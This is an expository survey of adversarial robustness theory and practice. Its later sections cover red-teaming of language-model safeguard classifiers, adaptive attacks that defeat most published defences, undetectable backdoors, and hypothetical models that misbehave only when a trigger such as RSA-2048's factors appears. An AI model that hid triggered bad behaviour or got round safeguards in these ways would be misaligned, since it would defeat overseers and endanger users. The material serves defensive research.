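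### Tasks that become hard when an opponent changes one bit

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) shows how to turn any hard learning problem into one that is easy to learn accurately but hard to learn robustly. The construction starts with a rule on bit strings that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It repeats every input bit $2k+1$ times and appends the correct answer as one extra bit. A learner that copies the extra bit has zero average loss.

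If an opponent can flip up to $k$ bits, a robust classifier still exists. It takes the majority in each block of $2k+1$ copies, which $k$ flips cannot change, and applies the original rule to the results. But the opponent can corrupt the answer bit with one flip, so a robust learner has to learn the original rule, which no efficient algorithm can do. The robust task needs no more examples than the original problem.

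The construction must start from a hard learning problem. As *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains, nobody can prove strong lower bounds against general computation, so hardness results for reasonable classes of rules need an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP. The alternative, which Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn took, is to prove hardness without such an assumption for a restricted family of algorithms.

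Their result covers statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm specifies a function that maps an input and its label to a value between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the input distribution, to within a small error. It does not have access to individual examples. Stochastic gradient descent, logistic regression and most other standard methods fit this description.

The task defeats these algorithms by giving its two classes matching averages. Suppose class A produces −1 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, while class B produces 0 with probability 2/3 and $-\sqrt3$ or $\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like standard normal noise. A query about the average of the number, its square or its cube therefore cannot distinguish A, B and the noise, even though every value from A is at least 0.73 away from every value from B.

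Bubeck and colleagues used longer lists of values that match $m$ moments, and blurred them slightly. They planted one of the two resulting patterns along each of $k$ secret directions in a $d$-dimensional space and filled the other directions with Gaussian noise. Someone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by measuring it along each of them and checking which pattern it fits. This still gives the right class after an opponent moves the input by a distance of order $\sqrt{k/m}$. Without knowing the directions, a learner has to search for them, and any one query can separate the classes from noise for only a tiny fraction of the possible choices of directions.

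The task so far is hard even without an opponent, so Bubeck and colleagues made accuracy easy by adding one coordinate that equals 0 for class A and a small number $\rho$ for class B. A linear classifier can use this coordinate to separate the classes, but an opponent who may move inputs by more than $\rho$ can erase the difference. A robust learner then needs at least $2^{d^c}$ queries for some constant $c > 0$, even if the error in each reply is almost exponentially small.

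The same task needs only modest data. Suppose there are $N$ candidate classifiers and one of them is almost perfectly robust. A candidate that an opponent can defeat on more than a share $\eta$ of inputs survives $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\eta)^n \le e^{-\eta n}$. The chance that any bad candidate survives is therefore at most

$$N e^{-\eta n},$$

which is small once $n$ is somewhat larger than $(\log N)/\eta$. Here $\log N$ grows no faster than $d$, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough. But a learner that compares all $N$ candidates needs exponential time.

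The theorem has two weaknesses. The robust classifier tolerates only small changes to the input, of at most about $\sqrt{\log d}$ when inputs have a typical length of $\sqrt d$. The theorem also doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples rather than averages, such as nearest-neighbour methods and methods that solve systems of linear equations. Bubeck and colleagues believed their task was hard for every efficient algorithm but could not prove it.

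### Replacing the restriction with cryptography

Cryptography relies on problems that are easy for anyone with a key and infeasible for everyone else. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) builds a task from a pseudo-random generator, a program that expands a short seed into a long string that looks like coin flips. The task is to tell the generator's strings from real coin flips, again with an extra coordinate that gives the answer away. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of a large number $N$ can recognise this generator's output. The proof that nobody else can do so efficiently relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption, roughly that recognising squares modulo $N$ is infeasible without the factors.

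If an opponent changes some bits, the person with the factors has to try every way of undoing the changes, which is efficient only if the number of changed bits stays constant as the strings get longer. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) noticed this limitation and removed it in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* by using an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a decoder can recover a message after some of its bits have changed.

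Their version needs only a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. Cryptography can hardly do with less. From a one-way function, cryptographers can build a keyed function $F_k$ that maps a string $x$ to a single bit and looks random to anyone without the key $k$. The two classes are

$$D_0 = \big(0,\ \text{Encode}(x, F_k(x))\big), \qquad D_1 = \big(1,\ \text{Encode}(x, 1 - F_k(x))\big).$$

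The first bit reveals the class. If an opponent erases that bit, a classifier that contains the key can still decode the message, compute $F_k(x)$ and compare it with the second part. This works even if the opponent flips an eighth of all the bits. A learner without the key has to predict $F_k$ on a string it has never seen, and can do no better than chance.

If a completely random function replaces $F_k$, there is no short key. A robust classifier still exists, but every robust classifier is slow because no efficient program can compute the function. Degwekar and colleagues prove this without a cryptographic assumption, but generating the examples is also slow.

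They give one more task, which they consider more natural. Its classes are the codewords of a random linear code and the same codewords with every bit flipped. A learner can use linear algebra to separate the classes and generate new examples of both. If an opponent flips a few bits at random, the classifier has to deal with noisy linear equations instead. This problem, called learning parity with noise, has no known efficient method. A similar construction that uses arithmetic modulo a large prime relies on a related problem, learning with errors (LWE).

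Under cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can also hide failures in it that no efficient test will detect, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts.

### Whether natural tasks are like this

Each of these tasks combines an unlearnable problem with a fragile clue that lets a classifier answer correctly without solving the problem. Together they show that robust learning can be infeasible even when accuracy is easy to achieve, a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient. Any proof that robust image classifiers are easy to learn must therefore use some property of images that these tasks lack. Such a property may exist, since none of the tasks resembles image recognition.

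Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, which suggests that natural tasks do have such a property. Suppose a task has an efficient robust classifier, but one efficient opponent defeats every efficient learner. When the opponent alters inputs sampled from each of the two classes, the resulting distributions must differ, because the robust classifier can tell them apart, but no efficient learner can distinguish them. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions can be used to construct a one-way function. If the task meets some further conditions, the result is a weak form of public-key encryption.

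So either robust learning is feasible or the task is a new source of cryptography. The three cryptographers wrote that it would be very surprising if public-key encryption arose from classifying images. They guessed, optimistically, that efficient robust learning algorithms exist for natural tasks but researchers have not found them yet.

The theorem supports this guess less firmly than it first seems to. It applies only if a single opponent beats all learners, whereas real attackers usually tailor their changes to one model. If each learner fails against a different opponent, the task could be hard without yielding any cryptography. "Efficient" here also means polynomial time, which includes algorithms far too slow to run. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn called hardness for natural distributions the most important open question about their thesis, and said there is no consensus on what a natural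 distribution of images looks like.

### Which assumptions still hold at the end of 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic shared new results on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie LWE and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. LWE hides a secret in noisy linear equations. In the unstructured version, all the coefficients are random. Deployed systems mostly use structured versions, which are more efficient because their coefficients follow an algebraic pattern.

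Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm for some structured lattices. For lattices of a fixed rank, its running time is $n^{O(\log n)}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, reported in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no improved attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream unstructured systems. The group took this as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. The new algorithm does not affect the construction by Degwekar and colleagues, which uses a random matrix and so relies on unstructured lattices.

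Even the structured systems in use are not in immediate danger. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that they use algebraic structures of degree 256, 512 or 1,024, while the attack gains an advantage only at extremely large degrees. According to CIRG, even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard versions. The attack still matters for learning theory, because its theorems describe how the required resources grow as problems get larger. A hardness theorem based on those structured lattices would now be much weaker against a learner with a quantum computer.

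The quadratic residuosity assumption is more exposed. It fails if someone can factor large numbers quickly, which a large quantum computer could do. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that the two companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name any scheme, so it gives no reason to conclude that factoring has become easy. Anthropic also reported that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect the new post-quantum standards.

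| Robustly hard task | Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret directions (Bubeck and colleagues) | None, but covers only statistical-query algorithms | Unaffected |
| Encoded random function (Degwekar and colleagues) | No cryptographic assumption | Unaffected |
| Repeated bits with an answer bit (Gourdeau and colleagues) | Some learning problem is hard | Not refuted |
| Encoded keyed function (Degwekar and colleagues) | One-way functions exist | Not refuted |
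| Noisy codewords, LWE version (Degwekar and colleagues) | Unstructured LWE is hard | No improved attack in Anthropic's results |
| Generator with secret factors (Bubeck and colleagues) | Quadratic residuosity | Fails against a large quantum computer; bearing of the December findings unknown |

The theory would change little if quadratic residuosity turned out to be easy to decide, since the version based on one-way functions proves a stronger result from a weaker assumption. There may also be a way to avoid cryptographic assumptions altogether. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives lower bounds for ordinary learning from NP-hardness, provided that the bounds take into account the number of samples as well as the running time. The repeated-bits construction leaves the number of samples unchanged, so such bounds should carry over to robust learning.

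### Why robustness can need more examples

In the tasks so far, the learner had enough data but too little computing time. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where no amount of computing power can make up for too little data.

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The inputs of one class scatter around an unknown vector $\mu$, and those of the other class around $-\mu$:

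$$x = y\mu + \sigma z,$$

where the entries of $z$ are independent standard normal noise. Let the entries of $\mu$ also come from a standard normal distribution, so that its squared length is about $d$, and set $\sigma = d^{1/4}/2$. The learner multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results to get a vector $w$. It then classifies a new input by the sign of $w \cdot x$.

One example is enough to train an accurate classifier. With $w = \mu + \sigma z$ and a new input $x' = y'\mu + \sigma z'$, the score $y'(w \cdot x')$ contains the signal $\mu\cdot\mu \approx d$. For large $d$, most of the noise comes from the product of the two noise vectors, whose standard deviation is $\sigma^2\sqrt d = d/4$. The signal is four times this standard deviation, so the classifier is almost always right.

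Now let an opponent change each entry of the new input by up to $\varepsilon$. The most damaging choice is to push every entry against the sign of the matching entry of $w$, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. After $n$ training examples, the entries of $w$ have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$, and the average absolute value of a normal variable is about 0.8 standard deviations. The damage is therefore about

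$$0.8\,\varepsilon\, d\,\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

To keep this below the signal $d$, the learner needs $n$ to be at least about $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. The table gives the quantities as multiples of $d$, for $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and $d = 100$ million, roughly the number of values in a 33-megapixel colour photograph.

| Training examples | Signal | Random noise (standard deviation) | Largest damage by opponent |
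|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 9.98 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

The opponent can change each entry by at most 0.25, while the noise already in each entry has a standard deviation of 50, which is 200 times as large. But the noise mostly cancels over 100 million entries, whereas the opponent's changes add up because they all lower the score.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better. After $n$ examples, the learner has a best estimate of $\mu$. Given those examples, new inputs from the two classes follow distributions of the same shape, one centred on the estimate and the other on its negative. If every entry of the estimate is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the opponent can shift both distributions to the origin, where they coincide and no classifier can beat chance. The entries have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and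 the largest of $d$ such entries is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times as big. The opponent can therefore do this when $n$ is below roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\log d)$. For the numbers in the table, four examples are too few for any algorithm.

The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every entry is $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each entry to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robustness as well. Black-and-white handwritten digits are close to this case, and a rounding step reduced the number of examples that networks needed to classify them robustly. Rounding made no significant difference on colour photographs.

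Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) replied in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the extra examples do not need labels in the Gaussian model. Their learner trains an ordinary classifier on the few labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for many unlabelled inputs, and then averages those inputs using the guessed labels. If two-thirds of the guesses are right, the wrong ones cancel half of the right ones, leaving a third of the signal. The noise in the average shrinks as more inputs are added, so the average still approaches the direction of $\mu$.

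Their proof requires 72 times as many inputs as the fully labelled method, but this factor does not grow with $d$, and the learner needs only as many labels as it would for accuracy alone. If only half of the unlabelled inputs belong to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total. For tasks like this one, the data needed for robustness is much easier to obtain when only labels are scarce than when inputs are scarce.

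### How many bits an opponent may flip

The Gaussian gap grows only as the square root of the dimension. Gourdeau and colleagues found a gap that grows much faster for monotone conjunctions, which are very simple rules that are true if every bit on a certain list is 1.

Suppose inputs have 1,000 random bits and the rule is one of two conjunctions, each over 40 bits, with no bits in common. A random input satisfies a given conjunction with probability $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. In a million training examples, the chance that either conjunction is true even once is about two in a million. The learner will almost certainly see only the answer "false", so it cannot tell which rule is correct. If it always answers "false", its average loss is practically zero.

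An opponent who may flip 20 bits can exploit this. In 56% of inputs, at least 20 of the 40 bits on the second list are ones. On these inputs, the opponent can set the rest of that list to 1, which makes the second conjunction true and leaves the first false. Any answer the learner gives on the changed input is wrong under one of the two rules, so its robust loss is at least 28% for at least one of them.

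Longer lists make examples of "true" exponentially rarer, but the opponent needs only half as many flips as the list has bits. Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that the threshold is about $\log n$ flips for inputs of $n$ bits. If the number of flips grows no faster than $\log n$, a learner needs only polynomially many examples, because it can identify a short list from the data and the opponent can rarely complete a long one. If it grows faster, no polynomial number of random examples is enough. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) strengthens this lower bound by showing that the number of examples must grow exponentially with the number of flips, and extends it to richer classes such as linear classifiers.

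All this assumes that the bits are random. With an arbitrary input distribution, robust learning can be impossible even if the opponent may flip only one bit. If bits 1 and 2 are equal in every training example, a learner cannot distinguish the rule "answer with bit 1" from the rule "answer with bit 2", and an opponent who flips either bit makes the two rules disagree. Gourdeau and colleagues prove a similar result for every nontrivial class of rules. A learner that can request labels for inputs it chooses avoids this problem. It could request the label of an input where bits 1 and 2 differ, and it can identify any monotone conjunction exactly by starting with all ones, setting one bit at a time to 0, and requesting the label each time.

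These results use a different definition of robust loss from the one given earlier. Gourdeau and colleagues compare the model's answer with the true rule's label for the altered input, whereas the usual definition keeps the label of the original input. Neither definition is stricter in general, since either loss can be zero while the other is positive. The usual definition is reasonable for changes that no person would notice, and it leads to much more favourable theorems.

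### Robust rules outside the class

Under the usual definition, learning theorists can say how many examples suffice for any input distribution. They measure the richness of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a class of VC dimension $v$ needs a number of examples proportional to $v$, and the learner can succeed by picking a rule from the class that fits them.

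Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a finite VC dimension also suffices for robust learning, but that the learner may have to return a rule from outside the class. Their counterexample uses $3m$ inputs whose neighbourhoods don't overlap. Each rule in the class answers "+1" everywhere except at $m$ points, each in the neighbourhood of a different input, where it answers "−1". No two rules answer "−1" at the same point, so no pair of points can receive all four combinations of labels, and the class has a VC dimension of only 1.

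Suppose the correct answer is always "+1" and only $2m$ of the inputs ever occur, those where one particular rule has no weak spot. A learner that has seen $m$ examples knows to protect the inputs it has seen, but at least $2m$ others remain, and it cannot tell which of them occur. Whichever rule it picks, about half or more of that rule's weak spots will probably lie near inputs that do occur, so an opponent can defeat it on about a quarter of the inputs that occur. By combining such sets for every $m$, Montasser and colleagues obtain a class for which no amount of data is enough. Even a learner that perfectly minimises the robust loss on its training data can fail.

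A majority vote among any three different rules solves the problem. No two rules share a weak spot, so at most one of the three is wrong at any point, and the vote is correct everywhere. The combined rule is not in the class, because every rule in the class has weak spots.

In 2019 the best general method of this kind could need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced the dependence to linear with a much simpler method. The method draws many random resamples of the training data, minimises robust loss on each, and combines the resulting rules by vote. Each rule may have its own weaknesses, but for most inputs no single alteration fools more than a small share of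 the rules.

A month later Hanneke (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, settled the question. If some rule in the class is perfectly robust, a learner can get its robust loss below $\eta$ with probability $1-\delta$ from

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\eta}\right)$$

examples. This is the same bound as for ordinary learning, so robustness has no extra cost in examples when the guarantee has to cover every input distribution.

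This is consistent with the Gaussian example. Linear classifiers on $d$ numbers have a VC dimension of about $d$, so the general bound on the number of examples is proportional to $d$. The Gaussian task needs one example for accuracy and about $\sqrt d$ for robustness, both well below $d$. The gap between the two appears because accuracy takes unusually few examples on this distribution.

The general method also replaces some of the need for data with a need for more computation. Montasser proved that a learner that repeatedly minimises robust loss may need at least $2^{v+1}-1$ rounds, however many examples it has. For a VC dimension $v$ of 10, that is 2,047 rounds, while ordinary learning needs only three. Many natural classes need far fewer, and for linear classifiers the number grows only in proportion to $v$. But each round requires finding the exact minimum of the robust loss, and for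 neural networks even checking the worst case near one input is NP-hard.

A model can need fewer training examples if it only has to withstand most of the possible alterations of an input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives classes of rules for which tolerating failure on a tiny fraction of alterations reduces the number of examples needed to that of ordinary, non-robust training. This tolerance matters when an opponent chooses the alterations, because the opponent will look for the ones that make the model fail.

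Assumptions about the inputs can reduce the computation needed. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) covers linear classifiers whose inputs follow a well-behaved, bell-shaped distribution. According to *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), its algorithm comes within about $\eta$ of the best achievable error and leaves few inputs close to the decision boundary, in time $d^{\tilde O(1/\eta^2)}$. This is polynomial in $d$ for any fixed $\eta$, but at $\eta = 0.1$ the exponent is around 100, before constants and logarithmic factors. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* also shows how to learn robust classifiers from a broader class when the inputs are Gaussian. It notes that without any assumption about the input distribution, learning the whole class can require exponentially many examples.

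## What adversarial training achieves

Engineers who want a robust model usually give up on finding the exact worst input and train on the worst one that a quick search turns up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues set out the standard recipe for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It aims to minimise the robust loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\ \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

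Here $S$ is the set of changes an opponent may make. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the opponent may raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Adversarial training optimises for the worst case only within a small box around each photograph, and for the average case across photographs. The box also leaves out many changes that people hardly notice. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that shifting or rotating a picture can defeat even state-of-the-art models.

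### The inner search and the outer update

The algorithm alternates between attacking the current model and correcting it. The attack, called projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in the box and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(\theta; x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ shows, for each colour value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Each step moves every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\Pi$ returns any value that has left the box to the nearest edge. If a colour value is 100 in the original photograph, for example, it may range from 92 to 108. From a random start of 103, with steps of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which $\Pi$ returns to 108. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps for every training image.

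The correction is an ordinary training step on the altered image $\hat x$ that the attack produced:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; \hat x, y),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. It isn't obvious that this lowers the maximum, since the worst image changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that it does for smooth functions if $\hat x$ is the true maximiser. At a maximum, moving the image slightly hardly changes the loss, so only the direct effect of the parameters counts. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds for their networks. ReLUs have a bend, and seven steps find only an approximate maximum. In their experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily anyway.

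An approximate search gives no guarantee because it finds only a lower bound on the maximum loss, and training can reduce that bound without reducing the maximum. This happened when Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a weaker attack that takes one large step. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that attack produces, but had no robustness to the multi-step attack.

Their best CIFAR-10 network shows the same dependence on the search, in a milder form:

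| Attack used in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| 7 steps | 50.0% |
| 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. Each figure is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, and a better search for adversarial examples could lower the figure again.

Experiments still give some reason to trust the search. For several images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points in the box. The attacks ended at many different altered images, but the losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that an opponent who uses only gradients will not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated images with a far higher loss might exist. These findings are compatible with the NP-hardness results, which concern the hardest networks rather than typical ones.

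### Where the benchmarks stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Its best result on CIFAR-10, the easiest benchmark of colour photographs in common use, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), whose largest network classified 73.71% of attacked images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that network first in June 2026. A month later, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on the same list, none published after 2024. So robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 28 percentage points in seven years and then stopped rising. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand classes, Chang Liu and colleagues had reached about 60% by 2023, against image changes half as large as those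 used on CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic photographs, and fitted the resulting losses with a formula:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The fit showed that earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, using the same amount of training compute.

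The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data. Reaching human level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times what the record network needed. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude is fragile, and this one assumes that nobody finds a better algorithm. Still, it makes it implausible that scale alone will be enough to reach human level.

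The ceiling is at 90% because the attack changes some images so much that people misclassify them too. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their network, and they often got them wrong. Assuming they would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had blurred the original object beyond recognition or turned it into something else, such as a horse into what looks like another animal. Without these images, the network scores 79.49% and the human average rises to 96.46%.

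The comparison somewhat overstates human robustness, because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for the images that would fool a human most. Three raters from the research team are also a small sample. Even so, the result shows that part of the measured error comes from the definition of robust loss, which keeps the original label however the image has changed. This accounts for about 7% of the test images, so the other 19 percentage points of error are real mistakes by the network.

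### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly after ordinary training, but only 87.3% after adversarial training. In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras, Mądry and others argued that such a loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data and computation.

The argument uses an artificial task with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus standard normal noise. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.87% of the time. If an opponent can change every feature by up to 0.06, it can shift the mean of that average from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, and a classifier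 that relies on the average is then wrong 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time with or without the opponent.

No classifier gets the best of both. After the opponent's change, the weak features of a $+1$ input look exactly like those of a $-1$ input. Where the reliable feature still reads $+1$, the altered input is indistinguishable from an ordinary $-1$ input whose reliable feature happens to be wrong. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs must answer $-1$ there. If its ordinary error rate is $\delta$, and the reliable feature is right with probability $p$, its accuracy under attack is at most

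$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

The theorem applies only if the robust features leave the label uncertain. If they always identified the label correctly, a classifier could use them alone without losing accuracy. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that photographs are closer to this case. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ in at least one colour value by about a fifth of its range, more than three times the gap needed to keep their boxes from overlapping. A classifier can therefore be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on those images. Yang and colleagues attributed the observed trade-off to training methods that fail to find such a classifier, or find one that does not generalise to new images.

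Later results mostly favour Yang's side. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so accuracy and robustness have both risen since 2017, with larger networks and several hundred million synthetic images. This fits the earlier finding that robustness can need more data than accuracy does, though not necessarily more labels. The best ordinary classifiers are still more accurate, at close to 100%, but nobody has shown that this gap is inherent for photographs. *VanillaBench* cautions that comparing leaderboards mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture, so it also collects the accuracy of the robust models' architectures after ordinary training.

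### The injury classifier

An image benchmark has a convenient definition of failure and a small region of inputs to search. Neither is available when the concern is a catastrophic action in some unforeseen situation. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried adversarial training without them in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a project that Paul Christiano had proposed and that they carried out at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

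A language model continued short excerpts from fan fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Injury stood in for catastrophe. The opponent could use any text at all, and human labellers decided what counted as an injury. The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets. Three rounds of adversarial examples followed:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would pass.
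- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones, which gave 12,514 more.
- Contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything gathered so far, keeping the total number of snippets constant. They then measured how long a contractor took to find a new failure.

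| Classifier | Minutes per failure, by hand | Minutes per failure, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 13 |
| After all three rounds | 44 | 26 |

Adversarial training doubled the effort required to find inputs that fooled the classifier, without visibly worsening its performance on ordinary text. Among 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. The team could use a very strict threshold, blocking any snippet with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. This rejected a quarter of harmless snippets, but the language model could generate another, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

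The paper presents this as progress. A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of the original announcement too positive. The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and "fell well short of that target". Random sampling still found failures, and training had not made them rarer. With about 40 minutes' work, a researcher found a snippet in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but the classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%.

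Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain was not real. Contractors reused a few simple tricks, and the classifier may have learned to recognise their style instead of injuries in general. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, because the instructions rewarded low classifier scores rather than severe injuries. The models were small, and at an ordinary 50% threshold the classifier passed more than 99% of held-out examples from the tool, most of which described injuries. The team did not take its result as evidence that the approach cannot work, since better execution might have changed it.

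Redwood also regretted its choice of task. A classifier that fails to understand a sentence will let an injury through by accident, which is a benign failure in Christiano's sense. A larger model would have done better, but that would have taught researchers little about malign failures. Redwood proposed to study tasks where only a competent model can cause the catastrophe, so a model with the right incentives should easily avoid it.

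### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Commercial language models now use a similar arrangement, with trained filters around the model that writes the text. In January 2025 Anthropic described classifiers trained on synthetic conversations, including many disguised requests for dangerous information. In an automated test, the share of attempts that got past the safeguards fell from 86% to 4.4%, and the system refused only slightly more harmless requests. Testers spent over 3,000 hours on an early version without finding one method that worked on all the forbidden questions. In a public challenge the next month, one participant found such a method for a later version. A successor in January 2026 combined similar classifiers with detectors that read the model's internal activations and need little computation. It refused about 0.05% of real traffic.

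Published defences have usually performed worse against determined attackers than in their original tests. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested twelve defences, some based on adversarial training, with attacks adapted to each. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported failure rates near zero. Mądry's table shows the same pattern, with far smaller differences between the rows. The filters that have resisted attacks best are those whose owners keep paying people to attack them and retrain on what they find. This makes successful attacks rare and hard to find, which may be enough against misuse by people with limited time, but it does not show that none exist.

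### Attacks that the adversary can only describe

All of these methods need an actual input to train on, and some dangerous inputs cannot be produced in advance. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. The factors are quick to check, but nobody could find them at the time. An adversary could search indefinitely without triggering the bad behaviour, but someone might later publish the factors.

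In a variant from Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), the trigger is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew in 2019 whether such a proof existed, so an adversary could not have shown that any input would set off the bad behaviour. A future date would also work as the trigger.

Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it describe a situation without constructing it. One such description, or pseudo-input, is "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer stronger than the model then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation. Christiano required that a good model be able to behave acceptably on every permitted description, and that the adversary be able to find a bad description easily if there is one. The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "an input that would make the model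 want to kill everyone", which no model could pass.

Hubinger preferred to permit any description and weight it by its probability. For a description $\alpha$, the training penalty is

$$\Pr(\alpha \text{ is true of an input in use}) \times \Pr(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha \text{ is true}).$$

If the overseer thinks one input in a million will contain the factors, and is 90% sure the model would then misbehave, the penalty is $9 \times 10^{-7}$. The objective now approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in use. This is an average and no longer strictly a worst case, but it covers situations missing from the training data.

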